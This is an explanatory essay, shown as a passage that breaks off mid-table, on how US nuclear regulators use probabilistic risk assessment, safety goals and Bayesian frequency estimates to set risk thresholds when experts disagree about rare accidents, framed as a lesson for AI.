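# How nuclear regulators set risk thresholds when experts disagree about the frequency of rare accidents, and what carries over to AI

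## What a reactor risk assessment calculates, and why its starting frequencies are disputed

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a nuclear reactor will have accidents of each kind and severity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, compares PRA results with numerical guidelines as one of several inputs when it decides what a plant may do. The method starts from the yearly frequency of events such as a large pipe break or a strong earthquake. Many of these events have never occurred at the severity that matters, and specialists' estimates of their frequency can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Nuclear regulators have about fifty years of practice in setting risk thresholds despite such disagreements. People who now want risk thresholds for AI systems also face disputed estimates, which are based on much less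 experience.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC guide for decision-makers, lists the three questions a PRA answers: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The first full PRA of a nuclear plant was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known in the field by its document number, WASH-1400. PRAs still use its basic structure.

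### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

Analysts begin with a list of initiating events, which are occurrences that could start an accident, such as a pipe break, a loss of power or an earthquake. They give each one a frequency, meaning the average number of occurrences per year. The NRC's fact sheet on PRA gives this example: "How often do we expect a pipe of this size to break?" If a plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year, the average gap between losses is twenty years, but two could come in the same month. For a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year (one in 10,000), the average gap of ten thousand years is a theoretical concept, as Siu and colleagues admit, but the frequency is useful because analysts can multiply it by other numbers.

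The multiplication follows an event tree. Analysts start with the initiating event and work forward in time, drawing a fork at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either safe shutdown or core damage. To get the probability at each fork, they draw a fault tree, which starts with a system failure ("no emergency water reaches the core") and works back to the combinations of stuck valves, dead pumps and operator mistakes that would cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to estimate their failure rates, so a fault tree can give a failure probability for a whole system that has never failed.

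In a hypothetical reactor, a pipe breaks on average once every 10,000 years, the emergency cooling system fails once in 100 demands, and a backup also fails once in 100.

| Emergency cooling | Backup | End state | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | safe | 10⁻⁴ × 0.99 = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| fails | works | safe | 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| fails | fails | core damage | 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ |

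A real assessment has thousands of such sequences. A Level 1 PRA adds up the frequencies of all those that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. Level 2 covers the escape of radioactive material and gives the large early release frequency (LERF), the expected number of accidents per year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. Level 3 covers health and other effects off the site.

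Suppose that two specialists disagree about the pipe. One thinks it breaks once in 1,000 years and the other once in 100,000. The last row becomes 10⁻⁷ for the first specialist and 10⁻⁹ for the second. The hundredfold difference remains because both starting frequencies are multiplied by the same failure probabilities. The total CDF is less sensitive to an error in one sequence. If a sequence supplies 1% of the total, its frequency has to be a hundred times too low before correcting it doubles the total. An error in a failure probability also changes a sequence's result proportionally, but operators can correct that error by testing pumps and valves, whereas they cannot test how often the pipe breaks.

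The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent. An earthquake might break the pipe, cut the power and wreck both cooling systems at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the extreme case, the two factors of 0.01 both become 1, and core damage is as frequent as the earthquake itself, 10⁻⁴ a year instead of 10⁻⁸. For hazards like this, the estimated frequency of core damage depends almost entirely on the disputed starting frequency.

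### Chance, ignorance and the lognormal distribution

PRA analysts separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation. If an event is known to have a frequency of exactly 10⁻⁴ a year, the probability that it will happen during a plant's forty-year licence is about 0.4%, but nobody can say whether it will. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the frequency itself, and this is what experts disagree about when they dispute how often a rare accident happens. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the number of times a pump will fail in the next series of trials is an aleatory uncertainty, while its underlying failure rate is an epistemic one that more trials would reduce. They add that the boundary between the two is a modelling decision, so an analyst has to state what the model treats as random.

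Analysts usually express that part as a probability distribution over the possible values of the frequency. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of outside advisers, describes this as normal PRA practice for initiating events. The distribution is very often lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. This suits quantities known only to within a multiplying factor, because a lognormal estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

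Two numbers fix a lognormal distribution. One is the median, the value that the true frequency is equally likely to lie above or below. The other is the error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median, where the 95th percentile is the value that the analyst is 95% sure the true frequency lies below. The mean, or probability-weighted average, follows from them:

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

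mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile. Siu and colleagues give the case of a CDF with a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th of 10⁻⁴. The median is 10⁻⁵, the error factor is 10, and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The gap between median and mean is modest there. It grows very fast as the error factor rises:

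| Error factor | Mean divided by median | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 63rd |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 100 | 50 | 92nd |
| 224 | 224 | 95th |
| 1,000 | about 6,700 | 98th |

This happens because the distribution has a long upper tail, where values are improbable but large enough to dominate the mean. Above an error factor of about 224, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile, so an analyst who reports the mean is reporting a value that is more than 95% likely to be too high under the analyst's own distribution.

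This matters because the NRC compares means, not medians, with its guidelines. Siu and colleagues defend the choice on practical grounds: the mean is a single, well-defined number and, unlike the median, reflects some of the uncertainty. As a result, a poorly known hazard can outweigh a well-known one that is probably more frequent. Suppose that equipment failures inside a plant contribute a median of 10⁻⁵ a year with an error factor of 3, and earthquakes a median of 10⁻⁶ with an error factor of 100. The median for earthquakes is a tenth of the median for equipment failures, but the mean is four times as large, at 5 × 10⁻⁵ against 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of the earthquake mean comes from the upper tail of the distribution, which nobody has observed.

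### Which starting frequencies people argue about

The frequencies of some initiating events are hardly disputed, because the events happen often. In *Initiating Event Frequencies and Trends*, a 2011 compilation of US plant records, boiling-water reactors had 150 general transients (ordinary upsets that force a shutdown) in about 180 reactor-years. That gives a mean of 0.84 a year, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.56 and 1.16, an error factor of about 1.4. The counts can also show change over time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) reports a statistically significant fall in losses of outside power over the ten years to 2022. Early PRAs had to rely on expert judgment for some initiating events, and Siu and colleagues note that the experts' frequencies turned out too high when the data came in. That is mildly reassuring about expert judgment, but it only tests judgments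 about events common enough to count.

Operating records give little direct evidence of how often large pipes break. A break causes a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) if it drains cooling water from the reactor faster than the normal systems can replace it. When the WASH-1400 team estimated LOCA frequencies, US commercial reactors had fewer than 200 years of combined operation, and the team relied mainly on records from oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for length. By 2004 there had still been no LOCA from a broken pipe, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development*. An earlier NRC-sponsored study had estimated the frequency of small breaks at 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and of large ones in pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000 years. Analysts can instead use the physics of metal to calculate how cracks grow, but these predictions commonly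 differ from each other by a factor of 100,000 or more. Past operation is also an imperfect guide to how an ageing plant will perform, because some forms of corrosion take many years to start and then spread quickly. The NRC eventually asked a panel of twelve experts to estimate the frequencies.

The frequencies of earthquakes, floods and high winds are harder to estimate than those of equipment failures. Pipes and valves in different plants are similar enough for analysts to pool their records, at least roughly, so every year of operation at any plant adds some information. For earthquakes, analysts have only the history of the ground under each plant, and the operating records of other reactors don't help them estimate the largest earthquake that the site will feel in ten thousand years. Siu and colleagues rate the treatment of some external hazards, including tsunamis, as less mature than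 that of failures inside the plant. In the 1980s, two large seismic studies reached very different estimates for the same American sites.

The dispute is therefore mostly about rare events, both internal and external, for reasons that reinforce each other. These events have happened too few times to prove any estimate wrong. Their error factors are large, so the upper tail of the distribution largely determines the mean. External events can also defeat several safety systems at once, which removes the small failure probabilities that would otherwise reduce the starting frequency's effect on the calculated risk.

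### WASH-1400 and the Lewis committee

All of this came up in the argument over the first PRA, WASH-1400. Earlier attempts to put a probability on reactor accidents had given wildly inconsistent results, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* records the doubts of Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Commission started the study in 1972 and put Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge. The work took three years and cost about four million dollars. His team estimated the frequency of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year and gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of 5 either way. Commercial reactors of that type had then run for some 200 reactor-years without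 a melt, about a hundredth of the time in which the estimate predicted one.

In 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of WASH-1400. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged event trees and fault trees a sound method and urged the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study gave little credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make the figure too high, and dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which would make it too low. They were sure only that the error bounds, a factor of 5, were "greatly understated", and could not say what the right factor was.

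WASH-1400 derived one of its failure probabilities from very little evidence. It estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the three fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred takes all the rods with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times higher. Lewis and colleagues thought the lower bound was absurd and saw no reason to assume the true value lay symmetrically between the two.

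They were less critical of the lognormal distribution. Some of the data in WASH-1400 did not look lognormal, but they doubted that the fits they had seen were wrong by more than a factor of two or three. That judgment holds for equipment with a failure record, but it cannot be extended to an event with no record, where there are no data points to fit and the mean depends on the shape of the tail. They also found that some readers mistook the medians reported in WASH-1400 for means and so thought the risk was lower than the study had estimated.

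The committee worried about relying on expert opinion where there is no experience at all, and gave the rupture of the reactor's main pressure vessel as an example. It did not object to expert opinion as such, and observed that racetrack odds are nothing but opinion yet match the results remarkably well over the long run. The comparison seems right, but it also shows the difficulty, because bettors see thousands of results, while a specialist in large pipe breaks may not see a single one in a whole career.

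The committee was blunter about external and common-cause events, and did not accept WASH-1400's conclusion that fires and earthquakes add only negligibly to the risk. In March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several supposedly independent safety systems, yet a reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important way for an accident to start. The study did analyse the fire in an appendix that answered comments on the draft. Four relief valves had failed five and a half hours into the fire because they ran out of compressed air. The appendix assumed that such failures come at random, and calculated a 63% probability that the valves could have failed sooner. The committee remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going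 500 on the next.

The reception of WASH-1400 was harsh enough that the NRC partly rejected its own study. Defenders replied that the core-melt figure was, if anything, too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the committee's findings with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that WASH-1400's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The committee had declined to say whether the central estimate was too high or too low, but it agreed with the institute that WASH-1400 had claimed far too much precision. Lewis and colleagues advised analysts with too little data to report bounds instead of a single number, provided that the bounds were narrow enough to be useful.

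## Setting the limit before the estimate is known

The year after the Lewis committee reported, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the NRC to consider numerical safety goals. Its members conceded that risk was hard to quantify and that engineering judgment would often be the only basis for a decision, but they thought numbers would provide a yardstick for that judgment. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the committee's office, covers what followed.

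US law set no numerical limit on risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of public health, but Congress did not define the term. Regulators had relied on conservative design rules without working out how much risk remained.

### From deaths to core damage

In 1980 the committee proposed trial limits on deaths and on damage to the reactor, including a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. Its members doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so they added a separate limit on the chance that a melt leads to a large release. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, arrived at the same frequency because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected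 to exist. Chauncey Starr of the industry's research institute proposed designing for a risk of 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year but accepting anything up to 10⁻⁴, so that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 without the risk exceeding the limit.

The NRC tried out draft goals for two years and adopted a final policy in August 1986. Its main aim is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The Commission, the group of appointees that heads the NRC, gave two numerical objectives for judging this:

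- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 puts these limits at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year. Each limit is 0.1% of an ordinary risk, so the ordinary risks are about 5 in 10,000 a year for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer. These come from mortality statistics, which hardly anyone disputes, so the Commission could set its limit without first settling how often reactors have accidents. The Commission chose 0.1% because it judged this low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not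 necessarily be significant.

The 1986 policy also suggested, for further study, that large releases of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent several years trying to define "large" and found in 1993 that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The limit would have become a new policy instead of a convenient stand-in for those objectives, so the Commission let the staff drop it.

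The substitutes that survived are a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and, from 1997, a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁵. The staff derived the release figure from existing PRAs, as the value needed to meet the prompt-death objective without undue conservatism. The core damage figure stands in for the cancer objective. Some arithmetic shows what each substitute assumes:

10⁻⁵ × (chance that a large early release kills an average neighbour) ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

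10⁻⁴ × (chance that core damage gives a person within ten miles a fatal cancer) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁶

Meeting the substitutes therefore guarantees that a plant meets the health objectives if the first chance is at most 5% and the second at most 2%. At a site so crowded or hard to evacuate that the chance of death is higher, a plant could meet the substitute without meeting the objective.

### What an earlier limit makes easier, and what it leaves out

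Comparing a plant directly with the health objectives requires a Level 3 PRA, which includes assumptions about weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation on health. Estimating the frequency of core damage requires only a Level 1 PRA. When the Commission first proposed a core-melt limit in 1982, it gave the uncertainty in PRAs as its reason, especially in their estimates of consequences. A limit on core damage also lets the NRC compare reactors without the differences between their sites. Operating experience can eventually provide evidence about the frequency of core damage, since a hundred reactors running for a century would have about one such accident if the true frequency were 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. No realistic amount of experience could confirm a death risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. But a core-damage limit still depends on the disputed frequencies of pipe breaks and earthquakes,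 because they enter at the first step of the calculation.

The limits leave out several risks. Both health objectives concern the risk to an individual, so they would be the same for a plant with a thousand neighbours as for one with a million. The Commission excluded sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. An NRC staff paper on updating the policy also lists the environment and the protection of workers as omissions.

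Contaminated land is the largest omission. In 1997 the staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that losing land can be a major harm to society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. They raised the subject again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and most of the advisory committee wanted to explore changes to the regulatory framework. In 2013 the Commission chose instead to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and said that economic losses did not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health. An accident that permanently displaced a hundred thousand people but killed nobody could satisfy both health objectives however often it happened. The core damage limit covers such accidents but gives them no more weight than a melt that the containment building holds in.

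### Goals, legal limits and screening values

A plant that misses the safety goals does not break any rule. The Commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. In 1990 it explained that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In 2001 it declined to issue a revised policy that would have included the core damage and early release figures, so the 1986 statement is still unchanged.

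The legal limit is adequate protection, which the NRC can require regardless of cost. The agency presumes that a plant complying with the regulations meets this limit, but can demand more if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known hazard is much more likely than people had thought. A revised earthquake estimate can therefore lead to a binding order even though no regulation sets a maximum core damage frequency for existing plants.

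A screening value determines whether a proposal gets further analysis, and it can restrain the regulator. The NRC must show a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost before it can order an improvement beyond what adequate protection requires at an existing plant. The staff treat a cut of 10⁻⁴ or more in mean core damage frequency as clearly substantial. If a plant's total frequency is 8 × 10⁻⁵, no improvement can reduce it by that much, however serious the neglected problem. The case for an improvement there depends more on judgment and on how well the containment would hold. A proposal that fails the screen normally goes no further unless a senior official decides that the screen should not apply.

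### The acceptance regions of Regulatory Guide 1.174

Most decisions in which these numbers matter are about changes to existing plants. An owner may want to test a valve less often or run the reactor at higher power. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out one way of justifying such a change. The change must comply with the regulations, keep sufficient safety margins, and preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The owner must monitor its effects afterwards. Any increase in risk must be small, and for this the guide gives numbers:

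| Region | Increase in CDF per year | Increase in LERF per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁷ | considers the change without requiring a calculated total |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | considers it only if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| I | above 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁶ | does not normally consider it |

The owner has to meet the limits for both CDF and LERF. Even in Region III, if total CDF appears to be considerably above 10⁻⁴, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to lower it. The NRC chose a stricter policy than letting plants increase their risk to the limit of adequate protection, because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry.

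The owner of a hypothetical plant wants to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer during repairs. The plant's mean CDF from everything except earthquakes is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The earthquake CDF has a median of 10⁻⁶ a year and an error factor of 100, so its mean is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the plant's total is 9 × 10⁻⁵. The longer repairs would add 2 × 10⁻⁶ from ordinary power failures and 4 × 10⁻⁶ from earthquakes, which can cut outside power and leave the plant dependent on its diesels. The increase of 6 × 10⁻⁶ falls in Region II. The new total of 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ is just under the limit, so the NRC can consider the request if the LERF figures also pass.

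Suppose another group of seismologists puts the median at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, with the same error factor. Given that error factor, the two groups practically agree. But the earthquake mean rises to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the increase from the longer repairs rises to 8 × 10⁻⁶. That increase is still in Region II, but the total rises to 1.23 × 10⁻⁴, which no longer meets the condition.

The NRC calls the lines between regions "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more closely as its numbers approach them. Near a line, the owner has to identify the main contributors to the risk, assess how realistically the analysts have modelled them, add up the effects of earlier changes, and say whether a smaller increase would be practical. In the diesel case, the owner might bring in a portable generator during repairs and include it in the PRA. It could also cut the extra repair time by more than seven-eighths,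 which would put even the higher estimate of the increase in Region III. Or it could argue that the earthquake analysis is conservative, though that would reopen the dispute that caused the difficulty.

An owner can also bundle several changes into one request and let decreases in risk offset increases. But the NRC says owners should not use a lower risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes, to offset a higher risk from likely ones, such as a broken steam generator tube. This restriction makes particular sense when experts disagree about frequencies, because an owner with a pessimistic earthquake estimate could otherwise claim a large reduction in risk for strengthening a wall and use it to offset a well-documented increase elsewhere.

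The blurring applies only when the NRC makes the decision. Owners who may approve changes themselves must treat the guidelines as firm and ask the NRC if a result exceeds them. Self-approval may soon depend more on calculated risk. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of 2026, would let owners use PRA results to show that a change they approve themselves adds no more than a minimal risk. It would also set thresholds for sorting events into categories. An earlier proposed rule on large pipe breaks, NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009), would also have built the guide's principles into regulations, and would have capped the combined risk of all later changes at a plant.

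### Mean or upper percentile

The diesel request failed because the NRC compares the mean with the limit, and the mean for earthquakes was fifty times the median. The main argument for using the mean is that a plant's mean core damage frequency is the sum of the means of its accident sequences, whatever the shapes of their distributions. Percentiles can't be added this way, because the sequences are unlikely all to be at the top of their ranges together. The mean is also the right number for predicting how many accidents a fleet will have. The advisory committee used means for its 1980 limits, partly to allow for uncertainty.

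The limit also has to suit the statistic it is compared with. The Atomic Industrial Forum wanted its proposed figures compared with means, and said that more conservative estimates of risk should be compared with higher limits. The NRC likewise says it uses means because of how it developed the guidelines. A regulator that kept the limit at 10⁻⁴ but switched from the mean to the 95th percentile would be changing the policy as well as the statistic.

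Even so, a mean below the limit leaves a fair chance that the true frequency is above it. With a mean of 9 × 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 10, that chance is about 22%. A regulator who wants to be 95% sure would compare the 95th percentile with the limit. The next table shows the highest median that would pass each test against a limit of 10⁻⁴, for a lognormal distribution:

| Error factor | Highest median if the mean must pass | Highest median if the 95th percentile must pass |
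|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

The percentile test is stricter than the mean test when uncertainty is moderate. In the last row it is more lenient, because it ignores how high the frequency might be in the remaining 5% of cases. So a regulator who adopts the 95th percentile out of caution gets the least protection where experts disagree most. The mean includes those cases, but at an error factor of 1,000, an analyst who cut the tail off at some physical maximum could get a far lower mean from the same evidence. I think the mean is the better test up to an error factor of perhaps 100. Beyond that, I think regulators should not decide a case on either statistic without examining what produces the tail.

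Analysts can also get the mean wrong. Suppose two identical valves must both fail, and nobody knows their common failure rate to better than an error factor of 10. If the true rate is high for one valve, it is high for both, so the correct mean for the pair is about seven times the product of their separate means. The NRC asks owners either to include this effect, called the state-of-knowledge correlation, or to show that it doesn't matter to the decision.

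### When a different model would change the decision

The calculated mean covers only the uncertainty that analysts have put into the model. For the rest, Regulatory Guide 1.174 refers owners to NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty in PRA, which distinguishes three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of inputs such as failure rates, and the mean accounts for it adequately. Model uncertainty arises when specialists disagree about how to represent something, such as operators' behavior under stress. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the PRA omits.

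To handle model uncertainty, analysts look for assumptions that could push the result across a guideline if they were wrong. They replace each one with a reasonable alternative, rerun the calculation and see whether the change stays in its region. In the diesel case, they would rerun the PRA with the second group's earthquake estimate and find that the request fails. The owner would then have to show why that estimate does not suit the plant, or offer extra safeguards or closer monitoring. Analysts can leave alone any disagreement that doesn't affect the outcome, even a hundredfold one.

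Under the industry's PRA standard, an alternative assumption counts as reasonable only if it has broad acceptance among specialists and a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. This excludes frivolous objections, but it could also exclude a minority view that later proves right, and in a field with few events there may be no quick way to tell the two apart. Earthquake analysts often avoid choosing between models by giving each one a probability and including all of them in the mean. The NRC warns that these probabilities are subjective, so plant owners still need to know how much the result depends on them.

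Completeness uncertainty comes from what the PRA leaves out, and no one can calculate its size. Owners can extend the PRA, show that the omitted hazards could add only a little risk, or accept a stricter guideline. They can also design the change so that it doesn't affect the omitted parts, for example by restricting it to full-power operation if the PRA leaves out accidents during shutdown. When the NRC revised the guide in 2018, analysts had no method for some influences, such as how management affects safety.

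### New reactor designs and Part 53

A limit on core damage makes sense for a reactor with solid fuel and cooling water, but less sense for a design whose fuel is already liquid. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any technology, and the agency published them as 10 CFR Part 53 on 30 March 2026. Applicants may choose Part 53 or stay with the older rules, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

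An applicant under Part 53 must have a PRA "or other systematic risk evaluation", according to American Nuclear Society's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026). If the evaluation produces no frequencies, the regulator has no mean frequency to compare with a limit. The proposed rule also called for a comprehensive risk metric, a measure of the plant's risk as a whole. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called this a departure from the NRC's earlier practice, in which risk metrics guided decisions but were not required.

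Under 2020 guidance for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, designers plot each family of accident sequences on a chart of yearly frequency against radiation dose at the site boundary, then compare the points with a target line. One point on the line is a dose of 750 rem at a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The staff caution that the line is not a legal limit. Designers also add up the risk from all the sequences and compare the total with the two health objectives of 1986. They therefore have to estimate the consequences of accidents as well as their frequency, which brings in uncertainty that owners of existing plants can avoid by using the core damage limit.

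### A full calculation for one site

In 1990 the Commission judged from a sample of PRAs that existing plants did better than the health objectives required. The NRC has since carried out a much fuller Level 3 PRA for a reference site with two nearly identical pressurized-water reactors. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, describe its scope as all internal and external hazards and every radiological source on the site. The agency issued a draft summary for public comment on 20 May 2026, under the notice *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, commented in July.

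Treating a draft as the answer would be premature, and even a final report would describe one site with its own weather and population. But the project does address something that the per-reactor limits miss. Suppose that two neighbouring reactors each have a core damage frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so both pass whether or not their accidents are linked. If the accidents are independent, the site has a core-damage accident about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ times a year. If every accident comes from an earthquake that wrecks both reactors, the frequency is only 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but each accident damages two cores and the emergency crew has to deal with both at once.

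## Estimating a frequency from few events or none

To compare a plant with any of these limits, analysts need a probability distribution for the frequency of each initiating event. They start from a distribution that reflects what they knew before looking at the operating record, then update it with the number of events in the record. The starting distribution hardly affects the result when the record contains many events, but it can determine the result when there are none.

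### From a count to a distribution

The standard method assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average frequency λ. The number of events in T reactor-years then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n events) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

Analysts usually express their prior knowledge of λ as a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/β. Bayes' rule tells them to multiply the prior by the Poisson probability of what they observed. The product is another gamma distribution, with parameters α + n and β + T, so the whole update takes two additions and the new mean is

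(α + n) / (β + T)

The prior therefore counts as α imaginary events in β imaginary reactor-years.

An analyst who wants to assume as little as possible uses the Jeffreys prior, which has α = ½ and β = 0. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed the rule behind it to give the same answer whether the analyst works with the frequency, its logarithm or the average time between events. The prior adds half an event to the count. Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, applied it to small pipe breaks in US boiling-water reactors, which had none in 574.5 years of operation between 1988 and 2007. The mean is 0.5/574.5, or 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year. They had also derived a figure of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year from expert judgments. If the experts' figure is right, there was a 79% chance of seeing no breaks in that time,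 so the record is consistent with their figure but is a weak test of it.

### Borrowing from other plants

If analysts believe all plants of a type share one frequency, they can pool the records by adding up the events and the years. If they believe the plants differ, they fit a gamma distribution to the spread of frequencies across the industry and use it as the prior for each plant.

Boiling-water reactors had 150 ordinary upsets in about 180 reactor-years. If every plant had the same frequency, 150 events would determine that frequency to within about 13%. The published range of 0.56 to 1.16 a year is much wider, presumably because some plants have more upsets than others. A gamma distribution with α = 21 and β = 25 reproduces that range and can serve as the prior for a single plant. Suppose one plant had 15 upsets in ten years. Its own average is 1.5 a year, but the updated mean is (21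 + 15)/(25 + 10), or about 1.03. The updated mean is closer to the industry average because the prior counts as 25 years of experience and the plant's record as only ten.

When the industry has recorded too few events to show how much plants differ, analysts can use a constrained noninformative prior. This prior takes its mean from the industry record but keeps α at ½, so the distribution stays broad.

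Before pooling data from different plants, analysts can test whether the plants' event counts vary more than chance would explain. But if no plant has had the event, all the counts are zero and the test cannot detect any real difference. The case for pooling then depends on whether the plants have similar pipes, water and inspections.

Pooling events over time can also mislead if their rate has changed. In *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) counted the cracks and leaks that needed repair in US reactor-coolant pipes wider than six inches. Boiling-water reactors had 648 up to 2004 and only 28 in the next two decades, after their owners changed the water chemistry, relieved stresses in the welds and switched to more resistant steel. In pressurized-water reactors the count rose from 2 to 8, although the second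 period had fewer reactor-years. An average over the whole period would be far too high for boiling-water reactors today and too low for pressurized-water reactors.

### No complete breaks in 20,000 reactor-years

US regulations require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with a double-ended guillotine break, in which the largest coolant pipe instantly snaps in two and water pours from both ends. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found no record of such a break in more than 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide.

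With the Jeffreys prior, the mean frequency is 0.5/20,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the 95th percentile is 9.6 × 10⁻⁵. A classical statistician uses no prior and sets the upper bound at the frequency that would give a 5% chance of seeing no events. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ of about 3/T, known as the rule of three, so the upper bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

Weaver and colleagues describe 10⁻⁵ a year as a typical threshold below which regulators treat an event as not credible. To show by the classical method that complete breaks are rarer than that, operators would need 300,000 reactor-years without one. About 400 reactors operate worldwide, so this would take another 700 years.

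The Bayesian result depends heavily on the prior. If an analyst starts from the older NRC-sponsored estimate for large breaks, 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and keeps α at ½, then β is 125,000, and the prior counts as six times as much experience as the world's reactors have had. Twenty thousand reactor-years without a large break lower the mean only to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The next table adds a pessimistic prior, an expert panel's mean of 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest openings (reproduced by Eide and colleagues), and a very broad lognormal distribution.

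| Starting distribution | Mean before | Mean after | 95th percentile after |
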